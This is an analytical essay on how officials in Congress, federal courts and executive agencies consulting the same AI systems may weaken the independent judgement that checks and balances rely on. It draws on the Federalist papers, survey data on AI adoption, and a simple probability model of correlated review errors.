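# Shared AI advisors across branches of government and institutional checks

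## What kind of independence do checks and balances need?

Checks and balances let one part of a government examine, block or undo the acts of another. Under the US Constitution, Congress makes the laws, the president and the executive agencies carry them out, and the courts settle disputes about what the laws mean and whether they are valid. For example, the president can veto a bill, the Senate can reject a nominee, and a court can strike down an agency's rule. Officials in all three branches now consult AI systems for this work, often the same few systems, but a check is of little use unless the branch that holds it can form its own view.

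Suppose the Environmental Protection Agency wants to limit a solvent in river water. Its staff ask a large language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text) to summarize the statute and draft a rule. The summary leaves out a recent amendment that exempts small factories. Months later, a congressional committee reviews the rule, and an aide who is short of time asks the same model whether the agency stayed within the statute. The answer also leaves out the amendment. Then a factory owner sues, and the judge's clerk, a junior lawyer who does research for the judge, asks the same model the legal question and gets the same incomplete account. Two other institutions have now formally reviewed the agency's work, but all three relied on something close to a single reading of the statute.

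The model in this story is an AI advisor, a system that officials or their staff consult for research, analysis, drafting or recommendations. It is a shared advisor because officials in two or more branches of the same government use it. The story is invented, but a mistake could realistically spread this way. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), which compared the reasoning of language models with the official statements of reasons for Romanian bills, concludes that a fabricated fact is more likely to get past a reviewer who lacks knowledge of the field and to sway a legislator who has no time to verify it. The main risk in that setting was the models' patchy knowledge of Romanian legislation, which was greater than the risk from any political bias.

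### Office, motive and judgement

People who call a branch "independent" may mean any of three things. Independence of office concerns who appoints officials, who can remove them and who pays them. Independence of motive means that officials want something different from the officials they check. Independence of judgement means that the two branches' views of a matter did not come from the same source. In the solvent case, the agency did not appoint the judge and cannot cut the judge's pay, and the committee's chair may detest the agency. The branches are therefore independent in office and motive, but not in judgement, at least on the one point that mattered.

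James Madison, who did much to design the American system, relied on independence of office and motive. In *The Federalist 47* (1788), he answered critics who said the proposed Constitution mixed the branches too much. He agreed that all powers in the same hands would be tyranny, but he took the separation of powers to forbid only that the people who hold the whole power of one department also hold the whole power of another. Short of that, each department may have a "partial agency" in the acts of the others, as departments did in the British government and in nearly every American state. *The Federalist 48* (1788) treats some mixing as necessary, since a department with no control over the others cannot check them.

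Branches of government shared advisors long before AI, as one of Madison's British examples shows. The king could consult the judges as one of his councils, and the same judges often joined Parliament's deliberations, though without a vote. They were in effect shared advisors, and Madison saw no threat to liberty in this. His test is who holds power, and an advisor holds none, so the solvent case would pass.

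*The Federalist 51* (1788) considers how to keep the departments of government separate, and argues that each should have "a will of its own". Ideally, the people would fill all the high offices through separate channels, and no department would depend on another for its pay. Madison allowed an exception for judges, because they need special qualifications and permanent tenure soon ends any sense of debt to whoever appointed them. The "great security", however, was to give officials both the constitutional means and the personal motives to resist encroachment, so that ambition would counteract ambition. The paper does not require the branches to form their opinions separately.

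In *The Federalist 73* (1788), Alexander Hamilton, Madison's co-author, defends the president's veto, first as a means of self-defence and then as a way to catch bad laws passed "through haste, inadvertence, or design". Without claiming that presidents are wiser than legislators, he argues that legislators sometimes err, and that errors become less dangerous the more often people examine a measure and "the greater the diversity in the situations of those who are to examine it". He thought it improbable that the same bad idea would take hold in every part of the government at once. A shared AI advisor can make this more likely, because what the examiners notice depends less on their position in government, even though they still work in separate institutions and answer to different people.

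Hamilton also explained why the Constitution did not copy New York's Council of Revision, in which the governor sat with senior judges to review every bill. Judges who had already given an opinion on a bill might be biased when the law later came before them in court, and working regularly with the governor might draw them into his politics. The first worry applies well to the solvent case, where a system that helped write the agency's legal justification later does the judge's research on whether that justification holds. A judge may cling to an earlier opinion out of pride, while a model may generate the same answer twice, but in both cases the second examination adds less than it appears to.

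A shared advisor therefore threatens independence of judgement first. This can happen without any change to officials' appointments, salaries or ambitions, as long as busy people put the same question to the same advisor. A shared advisor can also affect motive, though less easily. A committee chair will fight for the powers of Congress only after noticing that they are at stake, and many officials learn what is at stake from a summary. If the summary presents the solvent rule as a technical update, the chair sees no reason to fight it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) recommends that AI systems lay out trade-offs for officials and identify who wins and who loses under each option. It also warns of "values laundering", in which a choice between values passes for a neutral calculation, and of framing that manipulates deliberation instead of informing it. An official who relies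 on a model to identify winners and losers also gets part of their motive from it. The effect on motive is more speculative than the effect on judgement, because officials also hear what is at stake from voters, donors and lobbyists.

Sharing an AI advisor leaves independence of office as it was, with one qualification. Hamilton wrote of salaries that "a power over a man's support is a power over his will". An office that cannot do its work without a particular AI system similarly depends on whoever can change or withdraw that system.

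### Sunstein's six separations

Separation of powers determines who may exercise a power, while checks and balances determine who can stop them. Waldron, in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice?*, complains that writers often confuse the reasons for the two. Sunstein, in *The Separation of Powers Is a They, Not an It* (2025), also distinguishes them, and argues that even "the" separation of powers is a loose name for six propositions, each with its own justification. He was writing about institutions, not AI, but we can consider whether each justification applies to a shared advisor.

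| Proposition | Sunstein's main reasons | What a shared advisor could do to them |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature may not exercise the executive power | Enforcement takes a second, separate decision, which protects liberty | Weaken them: the second decision may repeat the first |
| The legislature may not exercise the judicial power | Congress will not judge its own statutes impartially | Weaken them: the court may get the same reading that Congress relied on |
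| The executive may not exercise the legislative power | The executive must get permission from an accountable body, whose deliberation also restrains like-minded groups | Weaken them in part: the executive still needs permission, but deliberation may narrow |
| The executive may not exercise the judicial power | The executive would be judge in its own cause | Weaken them: the agency's reading may reach the court through the model |
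| The judiciary may not exercise the legislative power | Judges lack accountability and information | Little: a model may supply information but cannot supply accountability |
| The judiciary may not exercise the executive power | Judges lack accountability and technical knowledge | Little, for the same reason |

Consulting an AI model breaches none of Sunstein's six separations of powers, since Congress still votes, the agency still issues the rule and the judge still signs the judgment. But it changes how much each separation is worth. Sunstein's account allows for this, because he insists that all six rest on empirical guesses about how institutions behave, not on logic.

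Sunstein argues that people have two layers of protection. After Congress makes something a crime, a prosecutor in another branch must decide whether to bring a case, and may decline. After Congress authorizes a regulation, an agency may answer "not now". The second layer protects people because the executive has "its own incentives and traditions", and so will sometimes decide differently from Congress. If both layers rely on the same source of advice, they will differ less often. That is not always a loss. Sunstein concedes that the second layer may do more harm than good where the executive is lazy or beholden to private groups.

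The ban on executive judging applies most directly to the solvent case. Sunstein points out that an agency has every incentive to settle hard legal questions in its own favour, so courts should have the last word on them. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* that judges must use independent judgement when they interpret statutes. The clerk in the story asked a model rather than deferring to the agency, but the model returned the agency's reading. The judge may therefore come close to handing the question to the agency without knowing it.

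### Would rivalry catch the mistake anyway?

A follower of Madison can reasonably reply that checks depend on ambition, and that rivals don't need different facts to fight. Opposing lawyers read the same cases and reach opposite conclusions because their clients pay them to. A committee chair who wants to embarrass the agency will ask the model for everything wrong with the solvent rule, not for a fair summary. And the factory owner, who stands to lose money, has hired lawyers who will very probably find the amendment and show it to the judge, even if the clerk's research left it out.

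This reply is right about the many errors that somebody gains by exposing, but it does less for the others. Suppose the summary had instead left out a duty to protect people who drink from the river. They may not know that the solvent exists, and they have no lawyer, so nobody with a motive looks for the omission. Madison's remedy also sets one interest against another, whereas *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* notes that a language model has no interests in the relevant sense. Economists usually explain bad advice by the adviser's diverging interests and correct it with incentives. An omission in a model's answer need not come from anyone's interest, so it may not naturally provoke an opposing ambition.

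The reply also assumes that the branches are rivals. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes dispute this in "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (*Harvard Law Review*, 2006), arguing that politicians compete far more as members of parties than as members of branches. Congress checks the president with some energy when different parties hold Congress and the presidency, but much of the rivalry that Madison counted on fades when one party holds both. Madison described similar evidence in *Federalist No. 50*. On a Pennsylvania council that was supposed to police breaches of the state's constitution, the same members opposed each other on every question, even when the questions were unrelated. He wrote that people who reason freely will disagree about some things, but that when a common passion governs them their opinions "will be the same".

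The American record gives Levinson and Pildes a fair amount of support. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* lists Watergate, the Church Committee's 1975 inquiry into domestic spying, and the Iran-Contra hearings, all of which set a Democratic Congress against a Republican administration. Both impeachments of Donald Trump fit the pattern. But a list of famous confrontations is a weak test because it leaves out cases that point the other way. Harry Truman investigated waste in war contracts while fellow Democrats ran both the Senate and the White House, and in 1966 William Fulbright, a Democrat, held televised hearings that challenged Lyndon Johnson's policy in Vietnam. Elinson (2023), in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, argues that scholars have underrated such conflicts within parties. An opposition majority's attacks on the president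 also differ from a defence of Congress as an institution, and Elinson adds in a draft of the article that even divided government has yet to produce a sustained defence of congressional power.

If rivalry between branches depends on which parties control them, so does the protection it offers against a shared advisor. Under divided government, the opposition has reason to investigate, and may well use the same model to do it. Under unified government, more of the checking falls to people whose job it is, such as committee counsel, auditors and judges. Their usefulness depends mostly on their judgement, which is what a shared advisor impairs. This also applies outside the United States. *Political Parties, Voting Systems, and the Separation of Powers* argues that parties and electoral systems can fuse powers that a constitution separates, or do the reverse. In a parliamentary system where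 one party has a majority, ministers and most legislators are on the same side from the start, so the courts and the opposition have to do most of the checking.

Courts are the hardest case for the Madisonian reply. Life tenure is meant to give judges little reason to compete with anyone. Hamilton wrote that courts have "neither Force nor Will, but merely judgment", a line the Supreme Court repeated in *Loper Bright*. The parties to a lawsuit bring their own motives, which helps a great deal, but the judge still has to decide which of them is right.

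### What the branches already share

Shared AI advisors would matter little if the branches already lacked independent judgment, and to some extent they do. Lawyers in Congress, the agencies and the courts went to the same law schools. In 2025, eight of the nine Supreme Court justices had attended Harvard or Yale. Government lawyers search the same two main commercial databases, Westlaw and Lexis. Congress and the agencies both commission reports from the National Academies of Sciences, and people in all three branches read the same newspapers. Congress has sometimes thought a common source dangerous enough to pay for its own, as it did when it set up the Congressional Budget Office in 1974, but usually it has not.

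Magill's *Beyond Powers and Branches in Separation of Powers Law* (2001) raised a more general version of this doubt. Dividing authority among branches matters only if the branches would decide questions differently, and she found that assumption "weakly supported and open to question". Officials' incentives, she argued, do not line up neatly with the branch they work in. This did not alarm her, because she thought power was already scattered among many officials with different constituencies, positions and "ways of doing business", who were unlikely to collude. If the branches were never very different, a shared advisor has less difference to reduce. But if safety depends on the variety of individual officials, a system that thousands of them consult could reduce that variety without any collusion, since it would change how they do business even though their constituencies stayed the same.

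A shared AI advisor also differs in kind from older common sources such as legal databases and law schools. Lawyers can read the same documents or learn the same methods and still disagree, but an AI advisor can supply the conclusion, the reasons and a draft. *Judge AI* (2026) offers limited evidence of the possible effect. It gave OpenAI's GPT a case that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier put to 31 judges and a group of students, and compared the reasons that each gave. GPT mentioned precedent 99% of the time, compared with 61% for the judges and 63% for the students. GPT never mentioned policy, while 16% of the judges and 63% of the students did. Some of the gap may come from the judges' shorter answers, which left them less room to mention anything, and citing precedent doesn't mean reaching the same result. Still, the comparison suggests that people with shared training vary more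 in their reasons than one model does across its own answers.

So the useful measure is how much sameness a shared advisor adds to what was already there, and this can vary by office. Without the advisor, the clerk in the solvent case might have spent two days with the statute and found the amendment. The committee aide, who had one afternoon, might have read only the agency's own summary of its rule.

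## How far do the branches already use the same AI systems?

In the solvent case, the agency's staff, the committee aide and the judge's clerk all put their questions to one model. Real officials choose among several products, and two people who open different products may still get their answers from the same model. They can share an AI advisor at four levels:

- the same product, as when a Senate aide and an agency lawyer both use ChatGPT;
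- the same model beneath different products, as when a court's research tool and an agency's in-house chatbot both pass questions to one OpenAI model;
- the same supplier, as when one office uses an older OpenAI model and another office a newer one;
- overlapping training data, as when models from rival suppliers learned from many of the same web pages, statutes and judgments.

People who use the same product usually also share its model and supplier, and often its settings and the documents it searches. People who share only a model may get different answers, because one product may search a legal database before it answers while the other relies on what the model learned in training. Sharing a supplier matters mainly because both offices then depend on one company, which can change or withdraw the advice they get. Nearly all large language models share some training data, but this overlap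 is the hardest kind of sharing to measure because suppliers publish little about what they train on.

### Congress

The two chambers have approved nearly the same products. In March 2026 the Senate's chief information officer approved three for use with official Senate data, in a memo that 404 Media published in *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot*. Every Senate employee could use Microsoft's Copilot immediately and would also get a free licence for either Google's Gemini or OpenAI's ChatGPT. The memo suggests using Copilot for research, analysis, drafting, summaries and briefing material. Senate staff had been able to try ChatGPT and predecessors of the other two since 2023, but only for evaluation or with non-sensitive data, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*.

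House staff are allowed to use the same three products and Anthropic's Claude. The New York Times (*ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*) took this list from POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps legislatures use technology and has reviewed both chambers' internal rules. Both chambers' lists were unchanged in June, according to Tews's interview with POPVOX's Aubrey Wilson (*Can Congress Use AI?*, 2026), and in August, according to The Washington Post (*Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*). In September NPR reported that Senate offices lacked the more advanced tools, so two offices with the same brand of chatbot may have versions that differ in capability.

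Two of the three approved products, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, were built on OpenAI's models, although Microsoft announced in September 2025 that it would add Anthropic's to some versions of Copilot. A Senate aide who checks ChatGPT's answer against Copilot's may therefore be asking an OpenAI model twice.

Approval is also weak evidence of use. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025 and let offices sign up from January 2026. The Washington Post reported that about half the licences were in use by August. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the Senate, or for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in either chamber. Each member decides how much their own office uses the tools, and Wilson told Tews that some offices have fully adopted them while others have banned them. Unofficial use makes counting harder. A former senior House staffer told the Post that his office subscribed to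 both ChatGPT and Claude, that staff used them as they liked, and that he wasn't sure what the rules were. NOTUS used House spending records for *Lawmakers Find a New Legislative Assistant* and found 19 member offices that had paid for ChatGPT Pro, but that count leaves out everybody on a free or personal account.

Much of what staff do with chatbots has little to do with checking another branch. They write speeches and press releases, sort constituents' mail and look up local reporters. But an aide told The Washington Post that the subcommittee he works for had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the members' questions. The choice of witnesses and questions largely determines what a committee learns about an agency, so this use comes close to the case in which shared AI weakens the checks between branches. Staff also use AI for legislative work. One Republican aide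 uses Copilot to write amendments to spending bills, and a staffer for Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted Claude's summary of a defence amendment into the public record with the chatbot's timestamp still attached. House guidance allows staff to use AI to help draft legislation but not to finalize it.

A product's settings can also differ between institutions. The House's Copilot has a filter that blocks criticism of parties, politicians or political groups. An agency's Copilot might not have the same filter, so a House aide and an agency official could use the same product and model and still get different answers about a cabinet secretary's record. This difference would do little to help a committee with oversight.

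Decker, in *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, ran the Congressional Record and the text of every bill since 2023 through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. In the most recent three months, Pangram flagged 25% of the documents in the Record. Most of these came from outside debate. Pangram rated about 26% of the "extensions of remarks", the appendix where members place tributes and commentary, as largely AI-written, but only about 3% of floor speeches. The analysis appeared on a personal blog, and Decker withdrew one result, on whether staffers carry their AI habits between offices, after finding a mistake. The larger problem is that a detector only identifies wording, so it would miss an aide who took an answer from a chatbot and then wrote the memo unaided.

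Congress's own research agencies could in principle give it a separate source of advice. In March 2026 the Library of Congress asked for $5.4 million for a central AI platform to develop and manage models for the Congressional Research Service, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). Congress would control the settings and the documents, though the platform might still run on a commercial model that executive agencies also use. Wilson (2026), in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, doubted that a larger platform would help without realistic expectations and support for staff. She told House appropriators that the research service had tested AI on bill summaries for years and still had thousands of bills without one. She also argued against buying custom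 models through multi-year contracts, because the commercial market changes faster than the contracts do. This is sensible advice about value for money, but it also pushes Congress towards the products that everyone else buys.

The executive's use of AI pushes Congress the same way. People familiar with House operations told The Washington Post that the chamber moved quickly partly to keep up with the agencies, and one said that without this "we're not performing effective oversight". A committee without AI tools may be unable to keep up with the volume of material an agency can produce with them. If it buys the same tools, it can read more of the agency's work, but its reading will be less independent of the AI that helped write it.

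### The courts

The best figures for any branch come from the federal courts. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 502 judges, chosen at random from the 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. Of the 112 who replied, 61.6% had used at least one of the AI tools listed in the survey in their judicial work. Only 5.4% used one daily, while 17.0% did so weekly, 19.6% monthly and 19.6% rarely.

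Westlaw's AI research tools were the most widely used. Of the judges, 38.4% had used them at least rarely, and 13.4% used them weekly or daily. ChatGPT came second at 28.6%, but only five judges (4.5%) used it weekly and none used it daily. About 21% had used CoCounsel, a legal assistant from Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, and about 15% each had used Copilot and Gemini. One judge had used Claude. The courts and Congress therefore had little overlap in the AI products they used at the end of 2025. Even if every congressional aide and agency lawyer had used ChatGPT daily, few of the judges who replied used it regularly.

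The overlap is larger when counted by underlying model than by product. Casetext launched CoCounsel on OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, and Thomson Reuters bought Casetext later that year. LexisNexis has said that its Lexis+ AI uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A judge who avoids ChatGPT as unreliable and uses a legal product instead may therefore still rely on an OpenAI model. Suppliers can switch models without changing a product's name, so these statements do not show which model answered a particular judge in December 2025.

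A legal product does give its underlying model the ability to search a database of real cases before answering. Jaitley and colleagues note that this reduces the risk of invented cases, but that other errors, such as a wrong summary of what a court held, are harder to remove. One judge described a clerk who tried an unidentified AI tool on a question she had already researched, and 10 of the 11 cases it cited were fake. Searching a database would probably have prevented that mistake. It would help the clerk in the solvent case less if the database contained the amendment but the model didn't identify it as relevant.

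Judges reported using AI mostly to find information. Thirty per cent used it for legal research and 15.5% to review documents, while 1.8%, or two judges, used it to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases. Only 4.5% used it to "inform decisions" and 1.8% to "make decisions". These last two figures probably understate AI's influence, since legal research informs decisions even when judges do not report it that way. Judges thought their staff used AI somewhat more than they did, and 39.8% reported that others in their chambers used it for research, though some said they did not know.

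Rules on AI differ from judge to judge. A third of the judges permitted it in their chambers, including 7.4% who encouraged it. Another 20.4% formally prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it without a formal ban, and 24.1% had no official policy. One judge who reported a formal prohibition still let clerks use Westlaw's AI for legal research, the most common use of AI.

The survey's 112 respondents came from a population of 1,738 judges. LawNext, a legal technology news site, gives the margin of error as about nine percentage points either way. That covers random sampling error but not the 390 judges who never answered, and who may differ from those who did. Of the judges who replied, 69 said they had used AI. If none of the nonrespondents had, the true share in the sample would be 14%, and if all of them had, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range shows how much the estimate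 depends on assuming that nonrespondents resemble respondents. Only six appeals judges replied, and the survey left out the Supreme Court, so it provides little evidence about the courts that settle the largest disputes between branches.

The wording of the questions also affected the answers. When asked about tasks rather than named products, 51% of judges said they did not use AI in their work. Fifteen of those judges had just reported using a listed tool, including three who said they used one every week. Some may have forgotten, and some may not think of a feature inside Westlaw as AI.

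The figures are also a year old. By March 2026 federal judges were increasingly exploring AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). One magistrate judge in Florida had used an AI tool during a hearing to research a point that had just come up. The same report describes lawyers as ahead of the courts, so even a judge who bans AI from chambers reads briefs that lawyers may have researched with it. Other judges encounter AI without choosing to, such as one who told Jaitley and colleagues about reading Gemini's answers when they appeared above Google's search results.

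### The executive

Federal agencies have bought AI on a larger scale than Congress or the courts, and partly through common channels. FedScoop reported that the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other agencies, arranged access to several suppliers' products for $1 or less for a year. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude on such terms to all three branches. That month the GSA also opened USAi, a service where agencies could try models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Department of Health and Human Services gave ChatGPT to all its employees in September, and in December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a chat service that began with Gemini and later added ChatGPT. According to the Pentagon, more than a million people had used GenAI.mil by February 2026.

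The two common measures of AI use are the number of users and the number of uses that agencies list in their inventories. A million users could all be people who tried a system once. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in 2025 that generative AI uses at selected agencies had risen from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, but one inventory entry may be a trial with ten people or a chatbot for a whole department. Neither measure distinguishes a lawyer asking what a statute means from a clerk tidying up an email.

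A product's name is a poor guide to which AI systems officials share, as the State Department's chatbot, StateChat, shows. It ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 until early 2026. After President Trump told agencies to drop Anthropic's tools, the department moved it to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat*. Both chambers of Congress had already approved OpenAI products. GPT-4.1's data ran only to May 2024, compared with June 2025 for the Claude model, so it could not have learned in training about a change Congress made to a statute in, say, the autumn of 2024. Any other office that relied on GPT-4.1 without a search tool would have had the same gap.

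The table lists what is public about each institution. Suppliers or reporters identified the models, which may have changed since.

| Institution | Systems available | Models beneath them | Known extent of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | About half of 6,000 Copilot licences in use, August 2026 |
| Senate | Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini | OpenAI, Google; possibly Anthropic in some versions of Copilot | No published figure |
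| Federal courts | No common public list; many chambers use Westlaw's AI tools, CoCounsel or ChatGPT | OpenAI beneath ChatGPT and, at its launch, CoCounsel; others only partly disclosed | About 22% of responding judges weekly or daily, December 2025 |
| Executive agencies | Varies by agency; includes StateChat, GenAI.mil and ChatGPT | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in StateChat, March 2026; Google and OpenAI in GenAI.mil | More than a million people had used GenAI.mil by February 2026 |

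Congress and the agencies use many of the same AI products, while the courts mostly use different ones. OpenAI and Google have users in all three branches. The public record is incomplete on which models each branch uses, and the model matters most to whether two answers contain the same mistake. "ChatGPT" on an approved list can mean several models of different ages, and a user may not know which one produced an answer.

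### Announced and operating systems abroad

The most ambitious plan to connect the branches through one AI system comes from the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to build a system that would link federal and local laws with court rulings, executive procedures and public services. The system would track the effects of laws and suggest changes, and the government forecast that it would speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%. The branches would share the system by design, since it would read the courts' rulings and propose the laws that courts later apply. But the cabinet announced only an office and a plan, which is not evidence that legislators, judges and ministries now take advice from one working system.

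China offers more evidence of actual use. In February 2025 the government of Futian, a district of Shenzhen, said it had deployed 70 "AI civil servants", built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for tasks such as processing documents. The next month The New York Times described Chinese officials adopting DeepSeek for court work and public hotlines. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so a court and an agency can each run a copy on their own computers. They would then share a model, and perhaps its mistakes, without relying on the company to keep a service running. Chinese courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party and do not check the executive as American courts do, which limits the comparison with the United States. Local governments also had reason to advertise their enthusiasm for a national success, so a launch may be weak evidence of daily use.

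Some public AI projects serve a single institution. In late 2023, Estonia began a pilot to develop two AI search assistants for its legislators, which Wilson (2025) presents as an example for Congress. A tool that only parliament uses can still run on the same model as a ministry's chatbot.

### Use on the same matter

The solvent case requires officials in different branches to consult the same system about the same question. No public data show how often they do. Congress and the courts do not publish full lists of approved tools, and Wilson complained to FedScoop that this makes it hard to compare the chambers with the executive. Even a full list would show only which tools people may use. To measure sharing on a single matter, a researcher would need dated records from each branch showing which model each official used and what they asked.

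The adoption figures don't show how often the branches consult the same model on the same rule. Suppose that half of agency drafters, half of committee aides and a fifth of judges' chambers consulted one model on a typical rule. If these habits were unrelated, all three would consult it on about 5% of rules. But they are probably related, because everyone who handles a long, technical rule has more reason to ask for a summary. The share could be well above 5% for such rules and well below it for short or famous ones.

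## When does a shared advisor let more errors through, and when fewer?

A shared AI advisor can make a bad act more likely to get past every branch, even if it improves each branch's judgement. It can also make this less likely. The outcome depends on how often the branches make mistakes without the advisor, how much they rely on it, and how often it is wrong. Nobody has measured these things for real branches, so this section uses a simple model with invented numbers to illustrate how they interact, not to estimate how often American checks fail.

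### Three reviewers and one advisor

Suppose an agency, Congress and a court each review a flawed act, such as the solvent rule, and any one of them can stop it. Each branch follows the advisor with probability *a* and otherwise judges for itself. The advisor misses the flaw with probability *e*, and a branch that judges for itself misses it with probability *q*. Each branch decides separately whether to follow the advisor, and branches that judge for themselves make unrelated mistakes.

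If the advisor misses the flaw, a branch can miss it by following the advisor or by failing on its own, with a total probability of a + (1 − a)q. If the advisor finds the flaw, a branch misses it only by ignoring the advisor and then failing on its own, with probability (1 − a)q. The act gets through only if all three branches miss the flaw, so we cube both probabilities and weight them by how often the advisor misses or finds it:

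P(all three miss) = e(a + (1 − a)q)³ + (1 − e)((1 − a)q)³

If three fairly careful branches each miss one flaw in five (q = 0.2) and have no advisor, all three miss the same flaw 0.8% of the time. If they share an advisor that misses one flaw in ten (e = 0.1), and each branch follows it half the time (a = 0.5), each branch misses 15% of flaws instead of 20%. But the chance that all three miss the same flaw rises to 2.25%, almost three times what it was.

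Nearly all of that comes from the one case in ten where the advisor misses the flaw. Each branch then has a 60% chance of missing it too, and all three do so 21.6% of the time. In the other nine cases, the advisor makes a joint miss very unlikely, but the chance was already small. An advisor twice as reliable as the branches therefore doesn't reduce the number of errors that get past all three. It would have to be about six times as reliable, missing fewer than about 3.3% of flaws.

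The table shows how the result changes with the quality of the branches and the advisor. In every case, each branch follows the advisor half the time.

| Case | One branch misses: alone | One branch misses: with advisor | All three miss: no advisor | All three miss: shared advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful branches, good advisor (e = 0.1) | 20% | 15% | 0.8% | 2.25% |
| Careful branches, very good advisor (e = 0.033) | 20% | 12% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
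| Careful branches, advisor certain to miss this flaw (e = 1) | 20% | 60% | 0.8% | 21.6% |
| Weak branches, good advisor (e = 0.1) | 50% | 30% | 12.5% | 5.6% |

Sharing helps most in the last row, where each branch misses half of all flaws on its own. Such branches often miss the same flaw by chance, so their independence gives little protection, and an advisor can make them much more accurate. With this advisor, sharing starts to help once the branches miss more than about 32% of flaws on their own.

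How much the branches rely on the advisor matters as much as how good it is. If the careful branches follow the good advisor only a tenth of the time, the joint miss rate falls slightly, to 0.74%, because they rarely follow it on the same case. The rate rises above its original level once they follow the advisor a little under a fifth of the time, and it reaches 10% if they always do. So any advisor that is better than the branches will help if they follow it rarely enough. Most federal judges in the December 2025 survey used AI monthly, rarely or never, so the courts may rely on it too little for it to do harm, though how often judges use a tool is a poor measure of how often they accept its answers.

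Having even one reviewer work without the advisor also makes a large difference. If the agency and Congress use the advisor but the court does not, 0.9% of flaws get past all three, almost as few as before anyone had an advisor. This is somewhat reassuring for now, since the courts mostly use different products from the other two branches, though some of those products may run on the same models.

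### What the model leaves out

The model uses the same advisor error rate, e, for every flaw. But an advisor that also helped draft the act, as in the solvent case, is likely to repeat its own omissions, so e may be close to 1 for those flaws. If half of the flaws in agency rules came from the advisor and it always missed them, careful branches would jointly miss about 12% of all flaws. The same arithmetic applies if somebody steers the advisor to overlook a particular flaw, for instance by changing its standing instructions, so a low average error rate offers little protection against such steering.

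People may also become less careful when they expect others to catch their mistakes. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* describes this as a problem for the separation of powers in general, and argues that American courts came to review ordinary economic laws deferentially partly so that legislatures would not rely on judges to protect against bad legislation. A shared advisor gives each branch another check to rely on. Suppose that careful branches relax once they have the advisor, and miss 30% of flaws instead of 20% when they judge for themselves. Each branch would still miss 20% overall, as it did before, so it would notice no change in its own performance, but all three would miss about 3% of flaws together.

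Other omissions make the model too pessimistic. It gives the flaw only three chances to be caught, leaving out outsiders such as the factory owner's lawyers. The model also overstates Congress's power. A committee that dislikes a rule can hold hearings, but Congress usually has to pass a law to overturn it, and the president can veto that law. If only the agency and the court can stop the rule, the chance that both miss the flaw is 4% without the advisor and 4.5% with it, so sharing an advisor makes little difference. Sharing does the most damage where several institutions can each block a rule.

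### Good acts that reviewers block by mistake

Reviewers also object to good acts. If any of three branches can block an act, and each wrongly objects to 10% of good acts, together they will block 27.1% of good acts when their mistakes are independent, but only 10% when they always make the same mistakes. Madison conceded in *The Federalist 62* (1788) that requiring two chambers to agree on legislation might sometimes be "injurious as well as beneficial".

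Suppose that 100 of 1,000 acts are flawed, and that each branch misses 20% of the flawed acts and wrongly objects to 10% of the good ones. Three independent branches let through about one flawed act and block 244 good ones. Three branches that always agree let through 20 flawed acts and block 90 good ones. Complete agreement therefore lets through 19 more flawed acts but blocks 154 fewer good ones. That is a better result unless a flawed act does more than about eight times as much harm as blocking a good one.

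For much of what government does, letting a few more errors through in exchange for less delay may be worthwhile. A small mistake in the rules for a grant is easy to correct, and delaying the grant for a year can also hurt people. The trade-off looks worse for acts that are hard to reverse, such as detaining people unlawfully or changing who can vote. The constitutional case for checks has always rested mainly on such acts.

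An advisor doesn't necessarily reduce false alarms either. A committee aide who asks a model for everything wrong with a rule will get a list of objections whether or not the rule is sound.

### How many independent judgements are there?

Statisticians have a compact way to express how much a group loses when its members make the same mistakes. The effective number of independent judgements is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

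where N is the number of judges and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's mistakes tell you nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always err together. Three judges count as three if ρ is 0, as one and a half if ρ is 0.5, and as one if ρ is 1. The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on surveys, where neighbours often give similar answers. The average of N correlated estimates is as uncertain as the average of a smaller number of independent ones, and the formula gives that smaller number. It also shows why adding judges eventually stops helping: however large N becomes, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine language models and found that they were worth about two independent judges.

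When the branches are careful and the advisor is good, the correlation between any two branches' errors is about 0.18, which makes the three branches equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. This effective number shows that several opinions may be worth fewer than they appear, but it is a poor guide to how often every check will fail at once. Three independent branches that each missed 15% of flaws would all miss the same one only 0.34% of the time. With a shared advisor, they all miss it 2.25% of the time, almost seven times as often, even though the same correlation only slightly worsens an average of their opinions.

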